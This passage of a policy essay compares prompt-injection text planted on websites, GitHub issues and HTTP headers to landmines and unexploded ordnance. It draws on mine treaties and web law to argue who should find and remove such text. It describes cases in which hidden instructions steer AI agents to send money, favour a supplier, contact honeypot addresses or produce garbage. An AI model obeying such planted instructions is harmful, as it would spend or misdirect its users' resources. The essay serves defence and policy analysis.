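Self-destruction reduces this dependence on the planter, because nobody has to come back for a device that disables itself. For anti-personnel mines delivered by aircraft, rocket or artillery, the Technical Annex of Amended Protocol II allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential component such as a battery irreversibly runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

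So out of 10,000 mines, up to 1,000 may be left after the first month, and up to ten may still be dangerous after the fourth. If the two mechanisms fail independently, and $p$ is the chance that the back-up fails, then

$$0.10 \times p \leq 0.001 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \leq 0.01$$

The back-up must therefore stop at least 99% of the mines that the first mechanism missed. Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked and guarded area.

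Adversarial text falls far short of this standard. When Khodayari and colleagues checked again after roughly three months, about two-thirds of the instructions in ordinary page elements were still there.

When Switzerland proposed requiring self-destruct and self-deactivation features for the bomblets in cluster munitions, China, Russia and Pakistan had reservations about paying for them and about altering or destroying existing stocks. The Convention on Cluster Munitions later exempted weapons with both features only if they also met three other conditions, such as containing fewer than ten bomblets, so its drafters evidently did not think the two features were enough.

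Adding an expiry date to a test payload (the planted text in a security test) takes a few seconds, so effort is a poor reason not to add one. Whether the date would have any effect depends on how the planter implements it.

Writing an expiry date into the instruction, so that agents disregard it after a certain day, is the obvious method but offers almost no protection. White recommends time limits and kill-switches for military code, which can check a clock and stop running. A written instruction instead depends on the agent to know today's date, read the condition and respect it, and the agents most likely to follow a planted instruction can't be relied on to do that. If an agent has already stored a summary of the instruction in its memory, the summary may have dropped the date. At best, a human who finds the text years later can see from the date that nobody needs it any more.

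A timer on the server works better. The researcher sets the page to delete itself when the test ends, so no agent can read it there afterwards. This is real self-destruction at the original address, but it doesn't remove copies in archives or in an agent's memory.

Some planted instructions depend on a resource that the planter can shut down, which is the closest equivalent to a battery whose exhaustion disables a mine. Khodayari and colleagues found 598 honeypot instructions, in which a site tries to expose an AI visitor by getting it to contact an outside address or do something else revealing. If the owner permanently closes the address, every copy of an instruction that depends on it becomes much less useful, including copies the owner doesn't know about. Unlike a dead battery, however, a closed address can start working again if its domain name expires and a stranger registers it. The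 stranger could then receive the agents' messages, so the planter has to keep the name or use one that nobody else can obtain.

Many instructions have no equivalent of a mine's battery, a part they need that eventually runs out. The line about pens needs nothing outside itself, and neither do the 8,469 instructions that try to make an AI system produce garbage. The safest instruction for a test is one that is harmless even when it works, such as a request for one unusual word in a summary. If its timer fails, the instruction that remains is only a nuisance.

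### Whether planting is already an offence

Current criminal law gives people who planted instructions a good reason to keep quiet if helping with clearance means confessing to an offence. The available legal analysis is mostly American and concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

Several offences in the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act require someone to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read this as a "gates-up-or-down" test, under which a person either may or may not enter a given part of a system. Khanna, an undergraduate writing in the *Cornell Policy Review*, argues in *Ignore Prior Instructions* that this test does not catch planted text. The planter puts words on a page without entering the victim's system, and the agent that reads them has permission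 to be where it is, so neither gains unauthorised access.

Some lawyers think manipulating an AI system can count as unauthorised access anyway. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a person who words a prompt to get round a model's built-in restrictions has bypassed a code-based gate. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) counters that calling such prompting hacking is a stretch. Both papers discuss someone who types directly into a chatbot. Even if Kilovaty is right about that person, the argument applies less directly to someone who plants instructions on a web page.

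Both Khanna and Kilovaty rely on the comparison with SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers unauthorised and illegal. The comparison is less helpful than it looks because an SQL injection attacker sends a command to the victim's own database, while the supplier with the line about pens publishes a page and waits for the victim's agent to fetch it.

The more promising offence is Section 1030(a)(5)(A), which does not require access. It applies to anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. The Act defines damage broadly enough to include corrupting data or making a system unavailable. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) lists prosecutions under this section for viruses, code that deletes emails, and bulk emails that overwhelmed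 the receiving system. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) highlights the same section, noting that many attacks on AI systems involve no unauthorised access.

Khanna raises two doubts about it. The first is whether ordinary language counts as a "program, information, code, or command". This seems the weaker doubt, as a sentence is surely information. The second, which is serious, is whether the planter "caused" a transmission to the victim's computer, given that the agent chose to fetch the page and then to obey it. Courts have accepted that a transmission can happen through a USB stick, which suggests that the sender need not deliver the data over a network. But a USB stick, unlike an agent, does not choose what to do with the data it carries.

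The section also depends on intention and damage. An instruction to delete a user's files fits the offence well if it succeeds. The line about pens probably doesn't fit, because it impairs no data, though the law of fraud might cover it. A site owner who plants text to make scrapers produce nonsense intends to impair someone's output, and so, oddly, might be closer to the offence than the dishonest supplier.

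None of this is a settled rule. In 2023, participants in the workshop behind *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* thought the legal issues were not yet understood well enough to justify comprehensive new liability legislation. Khanna now proposes widening "exceeds authorized access" to include cases where someone compels an authorised system to act outside its user's aims. Such a law would have to specify whether the access was by the agent or by whoever planted the instructions, and whether defensive text is exempt.

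### Site owners and the guarded minefield

A website operator who wants to keep AI scrapers away has the best claim to leave an instruction in place, and Amended Protocol II has a rule for a similar case. Article 5 allows an army to lay anti-personnel mines that never switch themselves off only if the area has a marked perimeter, soldiers monitor it, and a fence or other protection keeps civilians out. The marking must be visible to someone about to enter. The army must clear the mines before it abandons the area, unless another state's forces take over responsibility for them.

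For a website, the sign would be a notice that an agent reads before it reaches the instruction. Many sites already have a robots.txt file, which lists the parts of the site that automated visitors may visit. The fence would be a login or a block on automated traffic. Monitoring would mean checking which agents encounter the instruction and removing it when it is no longer needed.

Most of the defensive text on the web has none of this around it. Much of it is hidden, and 5,408 of the instructions that site operators placed are in HTTP headers. The server may send these headers to every visitor, so they can reach an assistant checking opening hours for a customer as well as a scraper. By analogy, this is indiscriminate under Amended Protocol II, which prohibits delivery methods that cannot be directed at a specific military objective.

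The usual defence is that robots.txt does not work, and Khodayari and colleagues note that AI agents do not consistently obey it. The agents may also have no right to be on the site. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent broke federal and Californian computer-crime law by operating on Amazon's platform. Schwarz, in *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, treats whether such agents are authorised as an open question. A win for Amazon would strengthen the case for keeping agents out, but it would not show that garbage text is a reasonable way to do it. The protocol's own test of precautions includes whether alternatives are available, so a site that can block scrapers should try that first.

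A warning need not weaken deterrence. Armies mark minefields partly because a visible minefield keeps people away, and Amended Protocol II has a term, "phoney minefield", for an area made to look mined that contains no mines. Similarly, a website can post a clear refusal to AI systems without including sabotage instructions. Warnings are harder to combine with bot detection, which relies on surprise. But most bot detection works by getting an AI visitor to include a harmless word in its answer, which does little damage to an agent with a legitimate task.

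Monitoring will be the hardest duty for small sites. The instructions that protect copyrighted work are on 357 hosts, which the researchers associate with larger content providers that probably have staff who could monitor them. The instructions that protect personal information are spread over 1,501 hosts, and on many of these, one person presumably added a line once and has not thought about it since. The treaty requires mines in an unmonitored minefield to deactivate themselves, which self-contained text cannot do.

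### Researchers, criminals and states

Security researchers should have the heaviest duty to clear the instructions they planted, because they are best able to do it. They are named on the published paper, their project files list the test pages, and removing the tests takes an afternoon, so "where feasible" would excuse almost nothing. They should also get the site's permission before planting a test in someone else's comment section, use a harmless payload, and plan its removal before putting it up. Kilovaty accepts that some manipulation of AI systems is legitimate security research, and a test that meets these conditions is much easier to defend as research than one the researcher has forgotten.

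Criminals who plant instructions on their own sites are both planter and party in control, so the treaty scheme gives every duty to people who will ignore it. The fake documentation page used to request $3 from coding agents was part of a live campaign, according to Paganini (2026), in *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending Money*, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attackers manipulated search rankings so that agents would find it. States could still punish such people. Amended Protocol II requires states to impose penal sanctions on people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians in breach of its rules, and domestic criminal law would have to do the equivalent for planted text. Removing the text would fall to the hosting company.

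The treaties might bind only one of these planters, a state at war, and only if its instruction was designed to kill or injure. If a state planted text in supply documents to make an enemy's agents misdirect fuel, Amended Protocol II would not apply, although other laws of war might. It would still be sensible for the state to follow White's recommendations, which are to review the operation for its likely spread and effect on civilians, build in a way to turn it off, and afterwards share enough technical detail for others to clean up. White expects secrecy to hinder this sharing, since disclosure can reveal a state's own vulnerabilities. The same problem arises with text, because wording that works against an enemy's model may also work against the state's own.

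### When nobody knows who the planter was

All these duties depend on finding the planter. White notes that tracing a malicious implant to its source often takes months, if it is possible at all. Mines at least provide some evidence, because Amended Protocol II requires newly made ones to be marked with the country of origin, the month and year of production, and a serial or lot number.

Text has no serial number, and its wording is poor evidence of who wrote it. The most common wording in the data of Khodayari and colleagues appears on 373 hosts, and the wording alone doesn't show which of their owners wrote it and which copied it. An account name helps only while the platform keeps it. Honest planters could fix their part of the problem by labelling each instruction with a contact address and a removal date, much as a factory stamps a mine. The labels would also help by making unlabelled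 text look more suspicious.

In all other cases, the treaties require the party in control of the ground to clear it without waiting for whoever left the explosives there, and any help from them is an extra. The states that used such weapons defeated the polluter-pays principle in 2003 to protect themselves, but the resulting rule is the only one that still works when the account that planted the instructions has been deleted.

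## Duties of those who control the place where the instructions sit

The party that controls contaminated ground can send engineers into it, while the army that shelled it from across the front usually can't. This is a good practical reason to make the party in control clear explosives it may not have fired.

The rule can be very unfair because, as Maresca notes, some affected countries took no part in the conflict and some lack the means to clear anything. Azerbaijan gives this unfairness as one of its reasons for staying out of the Mine Ban Convention. In a 2023 statement that UNODA (2025) reproduces, it said that responsibility for clearance "should rest with the state which deployed the mines", especially when they are on another state's territory. This is a good argument about who should pay for clearance but a weaker one about who should carry it out, because the mines stay in the ground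 while the two states disagree.

### The four steps in Protocol V

Article 3(2) of the United Nations' Protocol V requires each party to mark and clear the remnants in territory it controls, giving priority to areas that pose "a serious humanitarian risk". Under Article 3(3), the party must survey the threat, decide what is most urgent and practicable, mark and clear the remnants, and take steps to find the resources for this work.

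The survey comes first because nobody can clear what they haven't found. GICHD's *Mine Action and the Implementation of CCW Protocol V* (2008), a handbook from a demining centre in Geneva, calls survey information critical for setting priorities and choosing methods. For a website, a survey means reading everything the server sends, including what a browser doesn't display. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,996 instructions in structured data, mostly in descriptions that sites publish for search engines, which an owner proofreading the site in a browser would miss.

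Priorities depend on how much damage an instruction is likely to do while it waits. If $v$ is the number of agents that read it each day, $p$ the chance that an agent follows it, and $c$ the cost when one does, the expected damage per day is

$$D = v \times p \times c$$

Suppose 200 agents a day read the line about blue pens, which costs a firm $10 each time it works. A comment elsewhere on the site asks for $5,000, but only two agents a day read it. If $p$, the chance that an instruction works on an agent that reads it, is 0.6% for both, the line costs $12 a day on average and the comment costs $60, so the owner should deal with the comment first. The owner won't know $p$, which changes with each new model, but can usually make a rough ranking from the number of agents that read each instruction and the loss when it works.

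Clearing a country of explosive remnants may take years, so the ICRC recommends marking, fencing and risk education in the meantime. Most adversarial text doesn't need a separate marking step, because deleting a line takes less time than writing a warning about it. Marking still matters if the party in control has to wait to delete the text, for example until a contractor can change the site's template.

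The duty to find resources suits governments, which can ask the UN or other states for help. A small shop has fewer sources of help, though it can ask whoever built its website.

All four measures begin "as soon as feasible" after active hostilities end. Maresca points out that the parties need not wait for a formal peace, but the web has no equivalent to the end of hostilities because people never stop planting instructions there. The Mine Ban Convention is a better model because its duties also apply during war. When Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, the other members concluded that the treaty doesn't allow this, according to Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*.

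### Maintainers who could have deleted the text

GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss it in public, is a good test of whether access is enough. Anyone with an account can file an "issue", usually a bug report, and many projects use AI agents to label new issues or check them for duplicates. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched about 143 million issues, comments and similar items for text that GitHub doesn't display but agents receive, and found 43 attacks on other people's agents.

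A project's maintainers are well placed to clear these instructions. They can delete an issue from their own project, and they have a strong reason to, because the text is aimed at their own agents, which often hold credentials that let them change the code. Yet when the researchers checked again on 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were intact, and only one attacked project, Microsoft's Wassette, had removed the item. Of the nine that were not intact, seven disappeared when an account deleted repositories in which it had planted bait for other people's agents. Excluding the 13 attacks that people posted in their own repositories, at least 28 of 30 were still in place.

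The most likely explanation is that the maintainers never saw the text. Some of them had closed the affected issues, which is the normal way to finish with a bug report, but an agent can read a closed issue as easily as an open one. They had access and a motive to remove the text, but they lacked the survey that would have shown them where it was.

Deleting all hidden text would be a crude workaround. When Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks against five models, one small model carried out 8 of the 43, and removing hidden comments before the models read the items stopped all 8. But only about 2% of the hidden text addressed to AI agents was hostile. Much of the rest was projects' instructions to their own agents, so deleting it all across GitHub would destroy about 50 legitimate items for every attack.

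Deleting text from GitHub doesn't delete copies held elsewhere either. GH Archive, a public record of activity on the site, may keep the text of an issue that a project has removed. Nakibly and Babo have also published all their findings, which helps defenders but makes them the party in control of a small collection of attack text.

### Ten years, with extensions

Protocol V sets no deadline for finishing clearance, but Article 5 of the Mine Ban Convention, reprinted in the National Academies' *The Ottawa Convention and Amended Protocol II*, does. Each state must destroy the anti-personnel mines in its mined areas, or ensure that someone else does, as soon as possible and within ten years of the treaty taking effect for that state. In the meantime, it must make "every effort" to identify those areas, and must mark, monitor and fence them. Mined areas include land where people only suspect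 mines, so a state can't reduce its duty by declining to check.

A state that can't finish in time may ask the other members for up to ten more years. Its request must describe the work so far, the money and technology available, the obstacles, and how the delay will affect people, the economy and the environment. The members decide by majority vote. The state can apply again when the extension runs out, but must then account for what it did with the extra time. The treaty sets no limit on the number of renewals. Of the 63 states that have reported mined areas, 32 still have clearance duties, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Article 5*.

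The deadline is therefore partly a set time when a state must explain itself to the others. That requirement would also suit planted text, but a ten-year limit would not. Many instructions in ordinary page elements disappear within a few years anyway, so an owner could often meet the deadline by doing nothing.

Web law already sets much shorter deadlines, which run from a notice or an order. A 2021 EU regulation requires hosting companies to remove terrorist content within one hour of an authority's order. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without consent within 48 hours of a valid request. Trivial planted text, such as a line about blue pens, doesn't need to be removed that fast. For most planted text, a few days from discovery seems reasonable, with more time for an owner who can explain the delay.

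If the deadline starts at discovery, an owner can avoid it by never looking. The Mine Ban Convention prevents this by starting each state's deadline when it joins. Site owners would need a second deadline for surveying the site, perhaps once a year and whenever they redesign it.

### Legal authority and the power to delete

The Mine Ban Convention's duty covers areas under a state's "jurisdiction or control", so either one is enough. The duty can therefore apply to land that a state has legal authority over but a foreign army holds, and to land that the state holds but that legally belongs to someone else.

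The Falkland Islands show the difference. Argentina and the United Kingdom both claim the islands, and Argentine forces laid most of the mines there in the 1982 war. The convention's list of countries with mined areas includes both states. The United Kingdom, which controls the islands, finished clearing them in November 2020, more than three years before its extended deadline. The list gives no completion date for Argentina. Under the rule that Azerbaijan prefers, Argentina would have been responsible for the work, and the British would have had to let Argentine engineers in.

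On land, one force usually has to leave before another takes control, but several parties can have enough control over the same text to remove it. Suppose a stranger writes an instruction in a review on the hypothetical supplier's website. The stranger can log in and delete it, the supplier can delete it through the site's software, and the company that provides the review system can probably delete it too. The hosting company, which runs the server, may be able to remove it only by switching off the whole site.

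Whoever can remove the instruction with the least damage to everything else should therefore have the first duty to do so. For the review, this is the supplier, since nobody can count on the stranger. If the supplier doesn't respond within a set time, the duty should pass to the review company and only then to the hosting company. This order may be reversed for instructions in HTTP headers, because on some cheap hosting plans only the hosting company can change the server's settings.

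Jurisdiction also has a counterpart here, the legal power to make someone else act. A platform has this power over its users through its terms of service, and a government has it over companies in its territory. The treaty's wording on "ensuring" destruction fits both, since neither needs to edit the page itself.

Khodayari and colleagues found 221 instructions in page metadata, many of them in fields that social networks and messaging services use to build link previews. When someone shares a link to one of these pages, the service may store the instruction on its own servers, where the site's owner can't delete it.

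| Party | Detect | Mark | Report | Remove | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | Yes, by reading the full source of its pages | Yes | Yes | Yes, line by line | A habit of checking text that visitors can't see; any power over copies |
| Hosting company | In part, by scanning stored files | Rarely | Yes, to its customer | Usually only by suspending the site or account | Knowledge of what the text is for; a precise way to delete it |
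| Platform | Yes, across all its users' posts | Yes | Yes, to the people who run the affected pages | Yes, post by post | Knowledge of which hidden text its users want |
| Web archive | Yes, in its own copies | Yes, with a notice on the copy | Yes, to the original site | It can withdraw a copy from public view | Power over the original; a mandate to alter a historical record |
| Dataset maintainer | Yes, in bulk | Yes, with a list of affected records | Yes, to known downloaders | Only from its own files and future releases | Any reach into files that others have downloaded or models they have trained |
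| National authority | On public pages, and elsewhere with legal powers | By public warning | Yes | By ordering someone else to do it, or directly if a court allows | Everyday access to the text; authority abroad |

Platforms do best in this comparison, and their scale helps. Nakibly and Babo's software searched about 4,300 items a second for hidden text on one machine roughly as powerful as a laptop, so searching the whole collection would take about nine hours. Working out the text's purpose took much longer. About 4.9 million items contained hidden text, and the researchers needed two AI models and a manual review to narrow these to the 2,281 that addressed AI agents. GitHub could run the quick search itself and ask each project's maintainers about the results.

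### What hosting law already requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 covers companies that store material for their users. Under Article 6, a hosting company isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about, provided it acts "expeditiously" to remove the content once it does know. Article 16 requires every hosting company to accept electronic notices from the public. A notice establishes knowledge if it is precise enough for a careful company to recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. Article 8 rules out any general obligation to monitor stored material.

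In the terms of Protocol V, the EU's Digital Services Act gives hosting companies a duty to clear but no duty to survey. This works tolerably well for ordinary illegal posts because people see them and complain. Hardly anyone sees a hidden instruction, so the company hosting it may never receive a notice, and can then leave the text up and still be protected from liability. Companies may search voluntarily without losing that protection. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess each year how their services might spread illegal content, which is the closest EU equivalent to a survey duty.

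All of this depends on the instruction being illegal content. The Act defines this as content that breaks EU law or a member state's law, either in itself or in relation to an activity, but doesn't list what qualifies. A page designed to make agents send its owner $5,000 would probably qualify as attempted fraud. An instruction to delete a user's files could be illegal under a 2013 EU directive that makes it an offence to delete computer data intentionally and without right.

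The line about pens is harder to classify legally. If the agent were shopping for a consumer, the supplier might be breaking the rules on unfair commercial practices, but those rules don't protect a firm buying office supplies. No obvious law forbids site owners from planting text that spoils a scraper's output. For much of the text in the web surveys, then, a notice would create no legal duty to remove it, though hosting companies can still act under their own terms of service.

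Article 6 also protects only those who store material at someone else's request, so the supplier can't use it for a line the supplier wrote. It is a poor fit for web archives too, because they mostly collect pages on their own initiative.

British law comes closer to requiring a survey. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, services on which users share content must assess the risk of illegal content and remove it swiftly once they know about it. Fraud is one of the Act's priority offences. Under the Fraud Act 2006, a person can make a false representation to a machine, even if no human is involved. So a hidden comment falsely telling a purchasing agent that its employer has approved a payment could be fraud. A bare command to pay might not be, because it contains no claim that could be false.

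However, the Online Safety Act exempts services where users can only comment on or review the site's own content, which include many shops and news sites. A stranger's instruction in the supplier's product reviews would probably fall outside the Act even if it were plainly fraudulent.

American law imposes the fewest duties on hosting companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars treating them as the publisher of what others post, and courts have applied this even to companies that had received complaints. The section does not affect federal criminal law. Congress has created removal duties for copyright infringement and intimate images, but neither covers instructions to AI agents. Section 230 also protects companies that remove objectionable material in good faith. A hosting company in the United States can therefore choose, in most cases, whether to remove planted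 text or leave it.

### When a state cleans other people's machines

Governments sometimes do the clearing themselves. In January 2025, the US Justice Department announced that it and the FBI had deleted malware called PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Hackers sponsored by China had used PlugX to control computers and steal information since at least 2014, and most owners of the infected machines didn't know it was there.

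Every machine infected with this version of PlugX contacted the same internet address, and in September 2023 researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over that address (Botconf, *Unplugging PlugX*). *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay 2024) puts the price of such a takeover at $7. Over six months, the researchers saw infected machines connect from about 2.5 million different addresses in more than 170 countries, with 90,000 to 100,000 addresses active each day.

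Sekoia had paid $7 for the address, which let its holder send commands to all these machines, including one that made the malware delete itself. But Sekoia had no legal authority over any of the machines, and the governments that did had no easy way to reach them. Security Affairs reports that, because of the legal risks, the researchers let national authorities decide whether to remove the malware, an arrangement they called "sovereign disinfection".

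Sekoia built a website where each participating country could see its infected networks and choose which ones to clean. French prosecutors and police supervised the work. Of the countries that had infections, 34 asked for the records, 22 expressed interest in disinfection and ten went through with it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*. The campaign sent 59,475 disinfection commands to 5,539 addresses, about eleven per address, probably because several machines can share an address and infected USB drives can bring the malware back.

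Between August 2024 and January 2025, the FBI worked in the United States under nine warrants from a federal court in Pennsylvania. It first tested that the command didn't disturb the computers' legitimate functions or collect their contents. Afterwards it notified the owners through their internet providers.

Until 2016, American judges could, with few exceptions, authorise searches only within their own districts, which made an operation like this impractical. Wilde and Landi (2024) explain in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* that a revised court rule, Rule 41, now allows a single warrant if the suspects have hidden their location or the victims are in five or more districts. They also report that some legal scholars doubt whether such operations can survive a legal challenge when they rest on a procedural rule rather than legislation. Britain,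 France and Germany widened their own police hacking powers around the same time.

Nobody asked the computers' owners for consent. In the United States a judge gave permission instead, and elsewhere a government made the decision. It is hard to object strongly here, because hardly any owner would want to keep PlugX and the command only removed it.

Planted text on websites mostly lacks these advantages. Site operators wrote most of it themselves, and many presumably want it to stay. Deleting it would also change something they have published, so they should be able to argue their case before a court orders removal. The text also has no built-in command to delete itself, so officials would have to enter each site separately or order the hosting company to act.

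An agent's memory is more like a computer infected with PlugX. The firm in the hypothetical case didn't write the note about blue pens and doesn't know it is there, and deleting it wouldn't restrict anyone's speech. But to find the note, the authorities would have to read through the firm's stored business information, whereas the FBI could remove PlugX without looking at anyone's files. It would be better for the authorities to tell the firm what to look for and let it delete the note itself.

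State clearance could also discourage owners from clearing their own systems. Wilde and Landi raise this worry about malware, asking whether people will bother to update their systems if they expect the government to clean up after them. The problem would be worse with planted text, because owners already fail to look for it.

Asking each state for permission before clearing across borders respects its sovereignty but leaves a lot uncleared. Ten countries is about 6% of those with infections. The harm from planted text is spread even more unevenly, because a server in one country can serve the same page to agents everywhere, and that country's government may have no particular interest in removing it.

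A state could instead delete the text on a foreign server without asking. Wilde and Landi note that states broadly accept that such intrusions can violate sovereignty, but also agree that there are often valid justifications for them. If other states stay silent, repeated intrusions can gradually become accepted as customary law. Setting that precedent is risky when only a box of pens is at stake, because other governments could use it to delete foreign web pages they dislike. Sending the hosting company a notice is slower but much safer, and if the company ignores it, the state can ask the company's government to act.

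## Duties of later occupants

When a website changes hands, any adversarial instructions on it pass to the new owner, just as explosive remnants pass with land. The new owner didn't plant the instructions and may not know who did, but can delete them. Under all four treaties, control of the land is enough to create a duty to clear it. Two of the treaties also have rules for when control changes.

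### Handing over, losing and gaining ground

Under Article 5 of Amended Protocol II, the *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, an army that hands over a guarded minefield can leave the mines in place only if the other state's forces agree to maintain the fences and signs and eventually clear the mines. If the army instead loses the ground to the enemy, its duties lapse for as long as it can't carry them out, and resume if it regains control.

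Under Article 5(4), the force that moves in must maintain the existing protections "to the maximum extent feasible", and set them up where there are none, until the mines are cleared. This duty applies whether or not the force agreed to it.

By analogy, a seller who knows that a website contains such an instruction should delete it before the sale or get the buyer's written agreement to deal with it. An owner who loses the site to a hacker is excused only until they can regain access. A new owner should protect visitors before clearing the text. The owner of a 40,000-page site can't check every page on the first day, but can block automated visitors from the unchecked pages.

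Amended Protocol II allows mines to be transferred only to states and their authorised agencies. Its definition of a transfer excludes handing over territory with mines already in it. Without this exception, a state might break the rule by returning a mined province to its neighbour. Any future law against trading in attack text would need a similar exception, or people could commit an offence by selling a website that contained such text in a comment they had never noticed.

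### Contamination older than the rules

Under Article 1(4) of the United Nations' Protocol V, a state's duties to clear remnants, keep records, and protect civilians with measures such as warnings and fences do not apply to remnants older than its own membership. Article 7 gives the affected state a right to seek help, and any member "in a position to do so" must provide it where necessary and feasible, even if that member had nothing to do with the war.

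Protocol V's cut-off date depends on when each state joined, not on when anyone acquired the land. Two neighbouring states with shells from the same battle can therefore have different duties, and a buyer can't rely on the protocol to argue that a shell was there before the purchase.

A similar exemption for adversarial instructions would leave most of them in place for the first year. If a rule with this exemption had taken effect in October 2024, it would not have covered roughly 60% of the pages on which Khodayari and colleagues found instructions a year later. The exemption spares countries with many old shells an enormous clearance bill, but deleting a line of text costs very little.

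### Wartime bombs under private land

National law has to deal with the bombs that Protocol V leaves out. Germany has no single law on them. *Fragen zur Beseitigung von Luftminen* (2018), by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), explains that bomb clearance falls under public safety, which is a matter for the 16 federal states. Most states assign it to the municipalities.

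If there is a bomb under private land, the authorities direct their orders first at the owner or whoever has actual control of the land. The owner need not be at fault or own the bomb. The law treats the land and the bomb as a single hazard, so the owner cannot avoid responsibility by arguing that only the bomb is dangerous. In principle the owner must pay for the removal, although courts usually limit the bill to the land's market value after clearance.

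In practice, the federal states seem to pay for disposal. North Rhine-Westphalia usually pays for the search as well, but the owner may have to cover related work such as securing the site. Lower Saxony pays to defuse and remove Allied bombs on land that the federal government doesn't own, for reasons of fairness, according to its entry in a German catalogue of public services (FIM-Portal's *Kampfmittel*).

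Germany's federal government pays to clear all munitions on its own land and the former Reich's munitions elsewhere, while the federal states pay to clear most of the Allied bombs. This division weakly reflects the principle that the user of munitions pays to clear them. It dates from 1958 and 1959, and a constitutional amendment in 1965 preserved it.

Bavaria expects more of the owner. Its guidance on land that may contain munitions, *Vorgehen bei möglicherweise kampfmittelbelasteten Grundstücken*, makes the owner responsible for hiring a specialist firm. There is no central register of suspected bombs, so the firm has to work from local archives and wartime aerial photographs. The state survey office sells copies of about 64,000 such photographs, roughly a third of those available. The state's disposal service will destroy old munitions free of charge, but it won't certify that any land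 is free of them.

Dutch municipalities share the cost of finding and clearing wartime explosives. Each can recover 68% of what it spends from a fund that all municipalities support, according to Rijksoverheid's *Factsheet bommenregeling gemeentefonds* (2026). The scheme also covers chance finds by private people, but commercial companies normally have to pay their own costs. The fund's managers tightened their checks in 2024 at the municipalities' request, because companies' costs were ending up in the claims.

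The client's bill for a €100,000 search can therefore be €68,000 lower if the client is a municipality rather than a company. The Dutch municipality of Krimpenerwaard noted this saving when it planned a joint search with a property developer. Any fund for clearing websites would give companies the same incentive to have a public body place the order.

Searching is often the hardest part to pay for, because most suspected bombs turn out not to be there. The city of Salzburg examined 52 suspected spots on its own land between 1997 and 2002 and found three bombs. It then sued the Austrian government for about €925,000, or nearly €18,000 a spot. The government argued that its legal duty covered bombs someone had found or noticed, and that owners had to pay to check mere suspicions. A trial court largely sided with the city, and an appeal court sided with the government. Austria's Supreme Court,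 the OGH (2008), then set aside the contested rulings because the ordinary courts had no jurisdiction.

Adversarial text is much easier to search for than buried explosives. Software can search a small website in minutes, without anyone digging up a street, so there is a stronger case for expecting a new owner to search even without a specific suspicion.

### What the law expects of a buyer

American pollution law can be harsher on a later owner. Under the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act of 1980, often called Superfund, the present owner of contaminated land may have to pay to clean up waste that a predecessor dumped, even if the present owner was not careless. The law doesn't limit the bill to the land's value. When several parties are responsible and the harm is indivisible, each may be liable for the whole cost.

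Congress softened this in 2002 for buyers who investigate. Someone who buys land knowing that it is polluted can now avoid liability as an owner if they made "all appropriate inquiries" before the purchase. All the dumping must also have happened before the purchase, and the buyer must not be connected with those responsible. After buying, the owner must take reasonable steps to stop any continuing leak and must cooperate with the clean-up. Buyers who choose not to investigate lose this protection, so the rule removes the perverse incentive to remain ignorant of pollution.

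German soil-protection law, as quoted in a practice case for law students at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin, holds the polluter, the polluter's legal successor, the owner and whoever has actual control of the land responsible for cleaning up contamination. In the case, a buyer knew that a hat factory had once used the land but didn't test the soil. The argument against her is that she knowingly took a risk and so can't claim to be a victim. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted a version of this argument in 2000, when it held that an owner who knowingly took the risk may have to pay more for the cleanup than the land is worth.

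If a buyer finds an unexploded bomb or an adversarial instruction before the purchase, the price can reflect the cost of clearing it. A later owner who could easily have checked deserves less sympathy than one whom the seller deceived, but neither should leave the hazard in place while disputing who pays to clear it.

### Conficker, a worm that changes owners

The closest digital precedent is inherited malware such as Conficker, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another) that first appeared in 2008. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, 2026) reports that Conficker is still spreading through industrial networks, where the computers that control machinery may be decades old. It also reached the Gundremmingen nuclear power plant in Germany, the subject of Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022).

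Carhart's *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (2026) reports that it isn't unusual to find between 10 and 70 different worms in one network. Carhart and Hoff work for Dragos, which sells security monitoring to industry. Their cases come from organisations that asked for help, so the cases show how bad the problem can get but not how common it is.

Such infections are more likely to persist when a site changes owners. Carhart and Hoff explain that knowledge of the site's history and earlier incidents is lost, antivirus subscriptions lapse, and firewall exceptions accumulate. The new owners may not discover the worm until they first install monitoring equipment.

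They describe three choices for an operator who finds a worm: clean up immediately, plan the work for a scheduled shutdown, or leave the worm in place and record that decision. They consider a planned clean-up best for most infections that are stable and doing no harm. Leaving the worm requires a written risk assessment, continued monitoring, and agreement on what would lead the operator to reconsider. The record prevents a temporary decision from becoming permanent when the people who made it leave.

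Clean-ups have sometimes done more damage than the worm, so the third choice is less negligent than it sounds. Carhart and Hoff have seen computers run for years with a dormant infection, then fail when someone tried to clean them. In other cases, responders installed antivirus software without the manufacturer's approval, which voided support contracts and safety certifications.

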